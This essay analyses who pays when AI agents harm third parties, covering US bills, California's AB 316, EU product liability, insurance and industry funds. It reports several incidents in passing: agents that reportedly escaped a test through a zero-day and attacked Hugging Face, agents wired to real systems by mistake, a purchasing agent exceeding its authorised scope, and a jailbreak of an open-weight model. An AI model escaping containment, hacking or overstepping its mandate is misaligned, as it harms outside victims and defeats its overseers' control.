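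The comparison works well when an agent follows instructions and less well for the outage, which nobody told the agent to cause. Ferguson's remarks are also slightly at odds with his 2024 objection to an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that the agency should not penalise a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose product. The FTC has since cancelled that settlement. His two positions are consistent if whoever uses the tool is responsible, and they suggest that the design firm faces more risk than a distant developer.

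A speech does not create a legal rule, and the FTC Act gives private parties no right to sue. The small seller could file a complaint and hope the FTC acted on it. But the agency can force companies to produce evidence. It has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR that covers the controls on their agents and incidents outside test environments. Ferguson said that "audit trails tell the real story", which Zweifel-Keegan takes as a signal that companies need records of who authorised each task, and with what permissions and limits.

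California has gone further by statute. AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The operator could not use that defence against the small seller, but it could still argue that its conduct did not cause the outage, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. AB 316 also creates no new claim, so a seller who had no claim for lost sales before the act still has none.

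Two proposals in Congress would create new claims against developers. Representative Lori Trahan published a draft of the CLAIM Act in October 2026. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. This strict liability would close the gap left by the remaining 1%. It might also help a business that had lost only sales, depending on which harms the final text covers.

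The AI LEAD Act would instead apply product liability law to AI systems nationwide. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act* says private parties, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General could sue on grounds including defective design and failure to warn. In some circumstances, a deployer could be liable in the developer's place. The committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* describes a ban on contract terms that unreasonably limit liability between developers and deployers, or between either of them and consumers. The ban could matter to the design firm, whose claim against the operator is worth little if the operator's terms cap it at one month's subscription.

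### California's suit against OpenAI

Courts may soon have a chance to set the standard of care, because California has sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

The state's case is strongest on foreseeability. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into computers, so it had reason to expect that some of them would try to break into computers they were not meant to attack. A defendant can usually be held liable without having foreseen the exact course of events, as long as it could have foreseen harm of that general kind. OpenAI also failed to notice the attack while it was happening, which makes its monitoring look inadequate.

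Two facts favour OpenAI. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that the agents escaped through a zero-day vulnerability, a software flaw unknown to its maker, so OpenAI can argue that its reasonable precautions failed for a reason nobody could have predicted. Also, no employee had asked the agents to attack an outside company. This helps OpenAI less in a Californian court, because AB 316 would not let it argue that the agents had acted on their own. OpenAI could dispute whether AB 316 applies, since the act refers to harm to the plaintiff and the plaintiff here is the state.

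A judgment would probably help future claimants more than the victims of this attack. For example, if a court ruled that a company testing such agents must monitor their outgoing traffic, the small seller could argue that an operator must do so too.

### Europe's product rules and the ruling against Google

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. The manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect, even if nobody proves that the manufacturer was at fault. If a faulty component caused the defect, the component's maker is also liable. For the purchasing agent, the operator would normally be the manufacturer, and the developer's model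 would be a component.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- A court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and presumes a defect if it refuses.
- A court also presumes a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.
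- A manufacturer cannot escape by pointing out that the defect appeared after the sale, if the defect came from an update under its control.

The last rule would fit an operator whose update removed the pause between enquiries. Manufacturers can generally still defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available, although member states may withdraw this defence.

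These rules do not help the small seller. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they do not use for work. The recitals list pure economic loss among the harms that do not trigger liability by themselves. A person whose agent deleted her family photographs could claim the cost of recovering them, but a shop that an agent took offline has to rely on national law.

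In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made those national claims easier too. Courts could have presumed, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output, and could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. This would have helped the seller link the operator's carelessness to the flood of enquiries, though it would have left each country's rules on financial loss unchanged. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. For a European business that has lost only money, the chance of compensation now depends almost entirely on where it sues.

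Courts have begun to hold companies directly responsible for what their systems produce. In June 2026 a German court ruled that Google is liable for the AI summaries it shows above search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Google argued users can check the answers themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The court disagreed and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The tribunal that held Air Canada to its chatbot's advice used similar reasoning, but Google's liability does not depend on a customer relationship.

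Schneier calculates that Google could be publishing 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and five trillion searches a year. The real number is lower because not every search produces a summary, but it would still be large enough to make the ruling expensive if it stands. Google both built the system and publishes its output, so the court did not have to choose between a developer and a user. The ruling also concerns false statements, which can injure someone's reputation, and the law protects reputation even without physical damage. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, whom a Google summary wrongly identified as a sex offender, therefore has an easier kind of harm to sue over than a shop with no orders.

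### The intent problem

Some laws cover the small seller's kind of loss, but only if someone acted intentionally. The CFAA, the American hacking law at issue between Amazon and Perplexity, allows civil suits by victims as well as criminal prosecution. A victim generally needs losses of at least $5,000 within a year, and these can include revenue lost because a service was interrupted, which is what the seller lost in the outage. But somebody must have intended the unauthorised access or the damage, and the act excludes claims for negligently designed software. The seller's other option, a negligence claim, requires only carelessness but usually doesn't cover lost sales.

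Prosecutors face an even stricter requirement. Under Justice Department policy, they must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic directed their agents to attack outside companies. Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc).

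In 1988 Robert Morris released a program that spread much further than he had meant it to and disabled part of the early internet. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended to enter other people's computers, even if he had not intended the damage. That reasoning does not cover a rogue agent, because nobody intended even the entry. The Ninth Circuit's ruling in the Perplexity case does not solve this problem. It treats a person as the one who accesses a computer when an agent visits it, but unlike a shopper who asks an agent to buy something on Amazon, a company whose agent breaks out of a test has not asked for the visit.

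Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, considers the result absurd. He told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the attack would produce something like a signed confession. The substitution would change the legal result because a company can be criminally liable for what its employees do at work, but it would not always lead to a conviction. In Anthropic's incidents, as Techdirt explains, some test prompts described everything around the agents as a simulation, although a configuration error had connected them to real systems. An employee who sincerely believed that description would also have lacked a guilty mind, and the fault would lie with whoever set up the test.

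Lawyers and legislators have proposed several ways to close the gap:

- **Treat repeated incidents as knowledge.** Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and AI lawyer, argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know what its agents might do. This would need no new law. But knowing that agents sometimes hack is different from knowing that this agent is about to enter that computer without permission, and Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the CFAA as it stands.
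- **Lower the mental requirement.** Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would amend the CFAA so that operators and developers of agents face criminal and civil liability for hacking.
- **Leave intent out.** Ohm suggests relying on state tort law and the FTC's powers. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports that he also floated a right for consumers to sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent commits a cyberattack, and strict liability for serious physical injury or death.

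The Hawley-Murphy bill sets different liability tests for operators and developers, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to install reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack. "Operators" seems to mean whoever puts an agent to work, since Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan as covering reckless design by AI firms and reckless deployment by users.

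The developer's test is much easier to fail. "Should have known" is a standard of carelessness, and every developer of a leading model now knows that its agents can hack, so the only real question would be whether its safeguards were reasonable. That standard is sensible for awarding damages but severe for sending executives to prison, which Murphy has said they could face. Criminal law normally reserves prison for people who at least knew that they were taking a serious risk.

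Neither the bill nor Ohm's strict liability would help the small seller much. The design firm did not know that its agent would flood anyone, sending too many price enquiries requires no hacking skill, and nobody was hurt. Weil's warning is therefore most accurate for victims who lost only money and for those where the developer of the agent that attacked them took reasonable care. Other victims can already sue for negligence without proving intent.

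### Should developers or users pay?

Legal opinion in the United States is divided on who should pay when an agent harms someone. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they instruct the models to do. Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Schneier argues that an agent belongs to whoever deploys it, so a business should answer for its software as it would for a human writer, lawyer or doctor. Otherwise, he says, companies would have a reason to replace careful people with unreliable software.

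The economic argument for making developers pay is that they can often prevent harm most cheaply. Suppose that 100,000 firms use the purchasing agent and that the flood came from a fault in the shared software. The operator can repair it once for €2,000. Having every firm check for the fault at €50 each would cost €5 million, and most firms would not know what to look for. The developer or operator also sees reports from many users, and may notice a pattern in what each user would take for an isolated mishap.

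If the harm comes from the task, the advantage shifts to the user. A developer cannot know that one user's website list includes a hospital's fragile appointment system, or that another user has switched off every approval step to save time. If the developer pays for all harm, the second user has less reason to switch the steps back on. To protect itself, the developer would have to supervise what its customers do, and many would object for good reasons.

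People also disagree about who gains from an agent. The developer earns money from every agent and can spread the cost of accidents across all its customers. But a subscription at €20 a month brings in only €240 a year, so one €40,000 outage would use up a year's revenue from about 167 customers. The design firm, which no longer pays a human buyer, may gain far more than €240. The argument that whoever benefits should pay therefore supports charging the user at least as often as the developer, particularly when a cheap agent does valuable work.

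Whether the law makes developers or users pay matters less between companies that have a contract than one would think from the debate. Developers who must pay will charge more, and users who must pay will demand lower prices or a promise of reimbursement. The choice matters most where the price cannot adjust or nobody can negotiate: for consumers who accept standard terms, for models that people download for free, and for victims, who need to know whom to sue and whether the defendant has any money.

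Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are the hardest case for developer liability because the developer cannot monitor or withdraw the copies, or stop people from removing the safeguards. Full strict liability for harm the copies cause could lead developers to stop publishing models. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they strengthen defences and make the technology more transparent, according to 葉. 葉 also reports that a British security firm got past the safeguards of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and obtained dangerous material about terrorism and biological weapons. Exempting open models completely, however, would reward developers for giving up control.

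The EU's product directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product for sale is liable for defects. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. These rules put liability on a party that chose the component and can test it, but someone harmed by a hobbyist running a free model at home can claim only against the hobbyist.

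User liability has a similar problem with small users. A café that pays €20 a month for an agent cannot inspect it, and one outage could cost more than the café earns in a year. If users bore the whole risk, cautious small businesses might avoid agents or buy only from large companies that promise reimbursement, which would strengthen those companies. Less cautious businesses would use the cheapest agent and leave the people it harmed uncompensated.

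Some proposals are based on the view that fear of lawsuits makes companies secretive. *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, contrasts ordinary liability with immunity for companies that accept outside audits and publish information about their systems. PYMNTS reports that a bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis would limit developers' liability when licensed professionals use their products. Immunity in exchange for openness could produce better information about accidents, but it would also take compensation from victims, who had no say in the exchange. It is therefore easier to defend if victims can still claim from the professional or another source.

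Liability is probably best divided by the source of the harm. The developer and the operator should pay for faults they could have found in the shared software, and the user should pay for what it asked for, configured or failed to restrict. Hawley similarly separates reckless design from reckless deployment. But a stranger rarely knows whether the harm came from the software or from the user's choices, so the small seller should still be able to claim first from the party it can identify.

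### Evidence that would help to decide

The argument over the cheapest way to prevent harm depends on facts that nobody has collected systematically. The most useful evidence would be a large sample of incidents sorted by whether the cause was a fault in the model, a fault in the operator's settings, a careless instruction or an attack by an outsider. The case for developer and operator liability would be strong if four-fifths of the losses came from faults that appeared across many users. Liability should fall mainly on users if most losses came from those who had switched off safeguards or given agents far too much access. Companies know more about the causes than they publish, and they have an interest in describing ambiguous incidents as misuse, so independent reviewers with access to the logs should do the sorting.

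The most prominent cases cannot settle the question. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built the agents, ran them and gave them their task, so it would be liable under either theory. The German ruling has the same limitation. A more informative lawsuit would involve separate companies, such as a retailer using one company's agent that runs on another company's model.

Researchers could use changes in the law as natural comparisons. They could check whether operators began adding spending limits and enquiry caps in Europe after 9 December 2026, and whether they did so less for products sold only elsewhere. They could also compare member states that withdraw the defence based on the state of knowledge with those that keep it. If strict liability discourages open-weight releases, developers should release fewer of these models, or release them later, in places where they face it. The results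 will be hard to interpret because companies often sell the same product everywhere and also respond to publicity, customers and insurers.

An experiment could test the effect on users more directly. Participants would delegate purchases to an agent that sometimes harmed a third party, and researchers would vary who paid for the damage. If participants who had to pay set tighter limits on the agent and checked it more often, user liability would have a measurable benefit. If they took no more care but stopped using the agent, liability would mainly discourage delegation.

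## Making sure compensation can be paid

A judgment for €40,000 helps the small seller only if the party that owes the money has it. Suppose the design firm is liable for the outage but has only €10,000. If it also owes the supplier €28,000 for the chairs and goes bankrupt, the two creditors would typically share the €10,000 in proportion to their claims, and the seller would receive about €5,900. A firm that cannot pay for the whole loss also has less reason to prevent it.

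### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay in full what a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause a loss of $100,000. That person can lose no more than $30,000, so they take the same precautions as if the accident would cost only that much.

The design firm is in this position. Suppose that a €500 safeguard, such as a program that cuts the agent off when it sends too many enquiries, would lower the yearly probability of the outage from 2% to 0.5%. If the firm is strictly liable, the figures are:

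| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to the seller | 2% × €40,000 = €800 | 0.5% × €40,000 = €200 | €600 |
| Firm's expected payment | 2% × €10,000 = €200 | 0.5% × €10,000 = €50 | €150 |

The safeguard is worth buying, because it costs €500 and prevents €600 of expected harm. But it saves the firm only €150, so the firm doesn't buy it. The safeguard would save the firm more than it costs only if the firm had more than €33,333 to lose.

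The firm may also use the agent even when the agent does more harm than good. If the agent is worth €400 a year to the firm, the firm will run it, because it expects to pay only €200 in damages. Yet the agent causes €800 of expected harm a year, and even with the safeguard, the remaining harm and the safeguard's cost total €700.

Shavell shows that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, because a careful party then owes nothing. The safeguard would save the firm its entire expected payment, which is 2% of its assets, so any firm with more than €25,000 would buy it. A firm with €10,000 would save only €200 and would still skip it.

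The firm is also unlikely to buy insurance voluntarily, because three-quarters of the premium for €40,000 of cover would go towards covering the €30,000 that it could never have paid anyway.

### How a deposit or insurance changes the choice

If the firm had to deposit €40,000, it would risk the full loss. The safeguard would then save the firm €600, so the firm would pay €500 for it. But the firm has only €10,000, so it would have to borrow the rest or stay out of the marketplace. A €10,000 deposit would keep that money available to the seller, but it would not change the firm's decision about the safeguard, because the firm could already lose that much.

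Insurance covers compensation that the firm doesn't have the cash to pay. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium for full cover is €800 a year without the safeguard and €200 with it. If the insurer charges these premiums, the safeguard saves the firm €100 a year, because the safeguard and the lower premium together cost €700.

This works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm has the safeguard. If every firm pays the same premium, the safeguard costs €500 and saves the firm nothing. Shavell proves that compulsory full insurance in that case removes all incentive to take care, whereas an uninsured party with something to lose would usually take some. A firm with €35,000 would buy the safeguard if it were uninsured, because it would save €525, but would not buy it with full cover at a flat premium.

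*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares the two remedies with an example. An activity has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 100, whatever precautions people take. Some people would gain 15 from it and others only 5, so only the first group should take part. Requiring everyone to have assets of 50 deters the people who would gain 5, but it also excludes those who would gain 15 but have less than 50. Compulsory insurance, with a premium of 10, also deters the people who would gain 5, but it admits anyone who would gain 15 and can afford the premium.

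In Shavell's model, the best insurance requirement always does better than the best asset requirement if insurers can observe how careful people are. If they can't, either may be better. The model assumes that care changes the probability of an accident. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, instead assume that care reduces the size of the harm, and find that a complete ban on judgment-proof parties can be the best policy. An automatic stop for an agent often reduces harm in this way, by ending a flood that has already begun, so the marketplace should not assume that Shavell's ranking holds for every safeguard.

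### Four ways to secure payment

Users could be required to pay a deposit or take out insurance. Alternatively, the marketplace could guarantee payment to victims and fund the guarantee with fees. The law could also make the operator pay the victim first, then let it recover from the user the share of the compensation that was due to the user's fault. This is called recourse.

| Remedy | Cost to an honest user | Effect on care | When it fails |
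|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Tied-up cash: at 5% interest, €40,000 costs €2,000 a year | Strong, because the user's own money is at risk | The user cannot raise the money, or the loss exceeds the deposit |
| Compulsory insurance | A premium, here at least €200 a year, and inspections | Good if the premium reflects safeguards | No insurer sells the cover, or the policy excludes the loss |
| Host guarantee | A fee on each order | Good if the host charges risky users more | The harm happens outside the marketplace, or the host runs out of money |
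| Operator liability with recourse | A higher subscription, and perhaps rejection as a customer | Good for whatever the operator can see and change | The operator is short of money too, or the user runs the agent without one |

A deposit is the most expensive remedy for an honest user, costing ten times as much as the insurance in this example. Some users could also move their other assets out of creditors' reach, leaving only the deposit to pay compensation. The host guarantee would have helped the small seller only if it covered sellers' own websites, because the agent sent its enquiries there.

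One advantage of making the operator liable is that it can often see the danger. Shavell's 2005 article explains that making a second party liable puts both parties' assets at risk, but improves care directly only if the second party can observe what the first does. An operator can count its agents' enquiries and refuse to run an agent without a cap. It has a reason to do so, because it could recover at most €10,000 of the €40,000 from the design firm.

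The price could still be a problem. If each user's expected loss were €200 a year even with the safeguard, passing on that cost would nearly double a subscription of €20 a month. A small operator might also lack the assets to pay damages. Shavell cites research suggesting that companies liable for other people's accidents may deliberately keep less capital. Operators should therefore have to show that they are insured. The chair marketplace would do better to seek payment first from insured operators than from thousands of separate deposits. It could require deposits only from users who run their own agents.

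### The insurance market for agents

For years, ordinary commercial insurance policies covered some AI losses only because they did not exclude them, an arrangement known as "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Insurers now worry that a single faulty system could produce thousands of identical claims, and they have little loss history on which to base prices.

In the United States, the Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts standard wording that many insurers use. ISO filed new forms in multiple states, with a proposed effective date of 1 January 2026 (PropertyCasualty360, 2025). They include optional exclusions for commercial general liability, the basic policy that covers a business against claims by outsiders. According to *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), the broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury,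 property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Two narrower versions remove only part of that cover.

Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI, which covers any machine-based learning system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text or code. A purchasing agent built on a language model would fit this definition. Jergler quotes a lawyer, Alana McMullin, who sees more and more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions. These filings show insurers' interest in the exclusions but don't measure how many businesses have already lost cover.

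The exclusions matter more to someone injured by an agent-controlled forklift than to the small seller. General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so a claim for lost sales might have failed even under the old wording.

The law firm Fenwick finds that insurers in general define their AI cover more often by excluding risks than by promising to pay for them. But Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers, which cover losses from hacking and computer failures, are mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies. Most policies are written for a specific security event such as a break-in, so the difficult cases are those in which an agent causes a loss with access that its user deliberately gave it. Some insurers may decide that a costly choice by an agent working as designed is not a cyber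 event, which could leave the design firm without cover for the outage.

New insurance policies aim to fill this gap. In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell launched one for small and medium-sized American businesses that use agents. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the policy covers both the business's own losses and claims by third parties. It applies when, among other things, an AI tool exceeds its authorised scope, acts without required approval or fails to operate within established controls. The order for 200 chairs looks like a case of exceeding authorised scope. It is less clear whether the policy would cover the outage, because the firm never set a limit on enquiries, though the policy also lists unsafe outputs and unstable behaviour. Cowbell sells the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which generally means that a state guarantee fund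 will not pay claims if the insurer fails.

Some insurers are also trying to observe how careful their customers are. According to Fortune (2025), the start-up AIUC combines a safety standard, independent audits and insurance. The auditors try to make an agent leak data or act dangerously, and the price of cover depends on how safe the agent proves to be. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, another start-up, plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk.

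An audit and continuous monitoring provide different parts of the information that Shavell's argument requires. An audit of the operator's product could find that the agent has no cap on enquiries, but it would not reveal that one customer later switched off every approval step. Monitoring could reveal the change, although the insurer would then see much of what the customer buys.

The insurance market for AI is still too unsettled for a host to rely on. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that insurers are divided and lack a clear standard. If the marketplace required €40,000 of cover from every user now, it might exclude careful firms because they could not find a suitable policy. An operator can negotiate one policy for all its customers, and the marketplace can check whether that policy covers financial losses to third parties.

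The small seller could also insure itself. Claims Journal notes that lost business is commonly the largest part of a cyber claim. A policy that covered outages from any cause would pay without a lawsuit, even if the design firm had no money. But the seller would have to pay premiums to cover other people's mistakes, and the firm would have no added reason to buy the safeguard unless the seller's insurer could recover the payout from the firm.

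### Sharing a loss that nobody can trace

All these remedies assume that somebody can show whose agent caused the loss. This isn't always possible. Suppose that an employee of the design firm, an engineer at the operator and the agent itself all adjusted the price search on the same afternoon, and that no record shows whose change released the flood. For people and machines whose work is this closely connected, Beckers and Teubner propose "network-share liability", which works in two steps:

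1. **Attribute the act.** The law treats the wrongful decision as the act of the whole association. The seller must prove that the joint decision was unlawful and caused the outage, but not who contributed what.
2. **Divide the bill.** The association has no money of its own, so its members pay. Each member's share depends on how much it benefits from the association and how much control it has.

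They model the shares on market-share liability, which some American courts have used when people harmed by a drug could not tell which manufacturer had made their pills. For the €40,000 outage, a court might divide the bill like this:

| Member | Share of benefit | Share of control | Average | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design firm (user) | 30% | 10% | 20% | €8,000 |
| Operator | 40% | 60% | 50% | €20,000 |
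| Developer | 30% | 30% | 30% | €12,000 |

These percentages and the equal weighting of benefit and control are invented. Beckers and Teubner name the two criteria but provide no formula. If control counted three times as much as benefit, the firm would owe €6,000 and the operator €22,000. The inputs are just as debatable, because the operator's benefit could mean its profit from this purchase, which may be a few cents, or its revenue from the firm over several years.

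Shares are hard to measure, but this need not delay payment to the seller, because a company that coordinates the network through contracts would pay first. If that company is the operator, it pays the seller €40,000 and then argues with the firm and the developer about €20,000. It also bears the risk that one of them is bankrupt. Companies that already have contracts with one another can avoid most of the argument by agreeing on percentages in advance.

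Sharing the loss also weakens the incentive to take care, even if everyone can pay. The €500 safeguard prevents €600 of expected harm, of which the firm would save €120, the operator €300 and the developer €180, so none of them would buy it alone. They would all gain by splitting its price in the same proportions (the firm, for example, would pay €100 to save €120), but they would have to negotiate this first, and a consumer can't negotiate with a large developer. A court could reduce the problem by giving control more weight than benefit, so that more of the loss falls on whoever can install the safeguard.

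### An industry fund

Network-share liability doesn't fit the 500 purchasing agents that each send 20 harmless enquiries in the same minute. Their users and operators never worked together, so there is no association to hold liable.

Beckers and Teubner propose an industry fund for such cases, run by a public agency. The agency would collect contributions in advance, based on each company's market share. For the stock market, they suggest a fairly small access fee. If the agency needs to call on companies after a loss, it would choose them by their "problem-solving capacity", meaning their ability to repair the damage and prevent it from happening again.

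The model is the Superfund, which the United States set up in 1980 to deal with land contaminated by hazardous waste. Like the Superfund's administrators, the agency could do more than pay claims. It could order companies to undo the damage, make automated actions reversible, put barriers between systems, slow their connections or, as a last resort, shut down a dangerous system. After the outage, it could order operators to spread their agents' enquiries over ten minutes. The marketplace's queue already does this for enquiries that pass through it, but the order would also protect websites outside the marketplace.

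The Superfund pays mainly for clean-up and does not generally compensate private people for injuries or lost income, so it is a better precedent for these orders than for compensation. The funds that Shavell mentions in New Jersey and New York are a closer precedent for compensation. They pay victims of car accidents who cannot collect from the driver, and motor insurers contribute to the New Jersey fund.

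Market share is a poor guide to risk, although it is easier to measure than how much anyone contributed to a particular outage. If payments were based on market share, an operator with few customers whose agents send thousands of enquiries would pay less than a large operator whose agents send hardly any. Basing payments on automated traffic would be fairer if operators report it honestly and the agency can check their figures against websites' records.

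The objection about incentives is more serious. Suppose that the fund pays for ten outages a year at €40,000 each, and that one operator, with a quarter of the market, contributes €100,000. For €50,000 it could change its agents and prevent two of the outages, which would save the fund €80,000. But its own contribution would fall by only €20,000, so it has no financial reason to make the change. Insurance with a flat premium has the same weakness.

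The agency could respond by charging less to operators whose agents queue their enquiries and stop when a site slows down. It can observe these precautions even when it can't tell whose agent caused an outage. It should also recover money from anyone later shown to be at fault, so that the fund does not protect careless companies. Its power to give orders also helps, but Shavell points out that safety rules are limited by what the regulator knows, and that a company that obeys them does not pay for the harm it still causes.

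Choosing companies by their capacity to solve problems also penalizes those that build that capacity. An operator that hires engineers to study how agents interact becomes the obvious company to call on after the next outage, while a less capable competitor is left alone. The agency could avoid penalizing the operator by paying it from the fund for any repairs beyond its own share.
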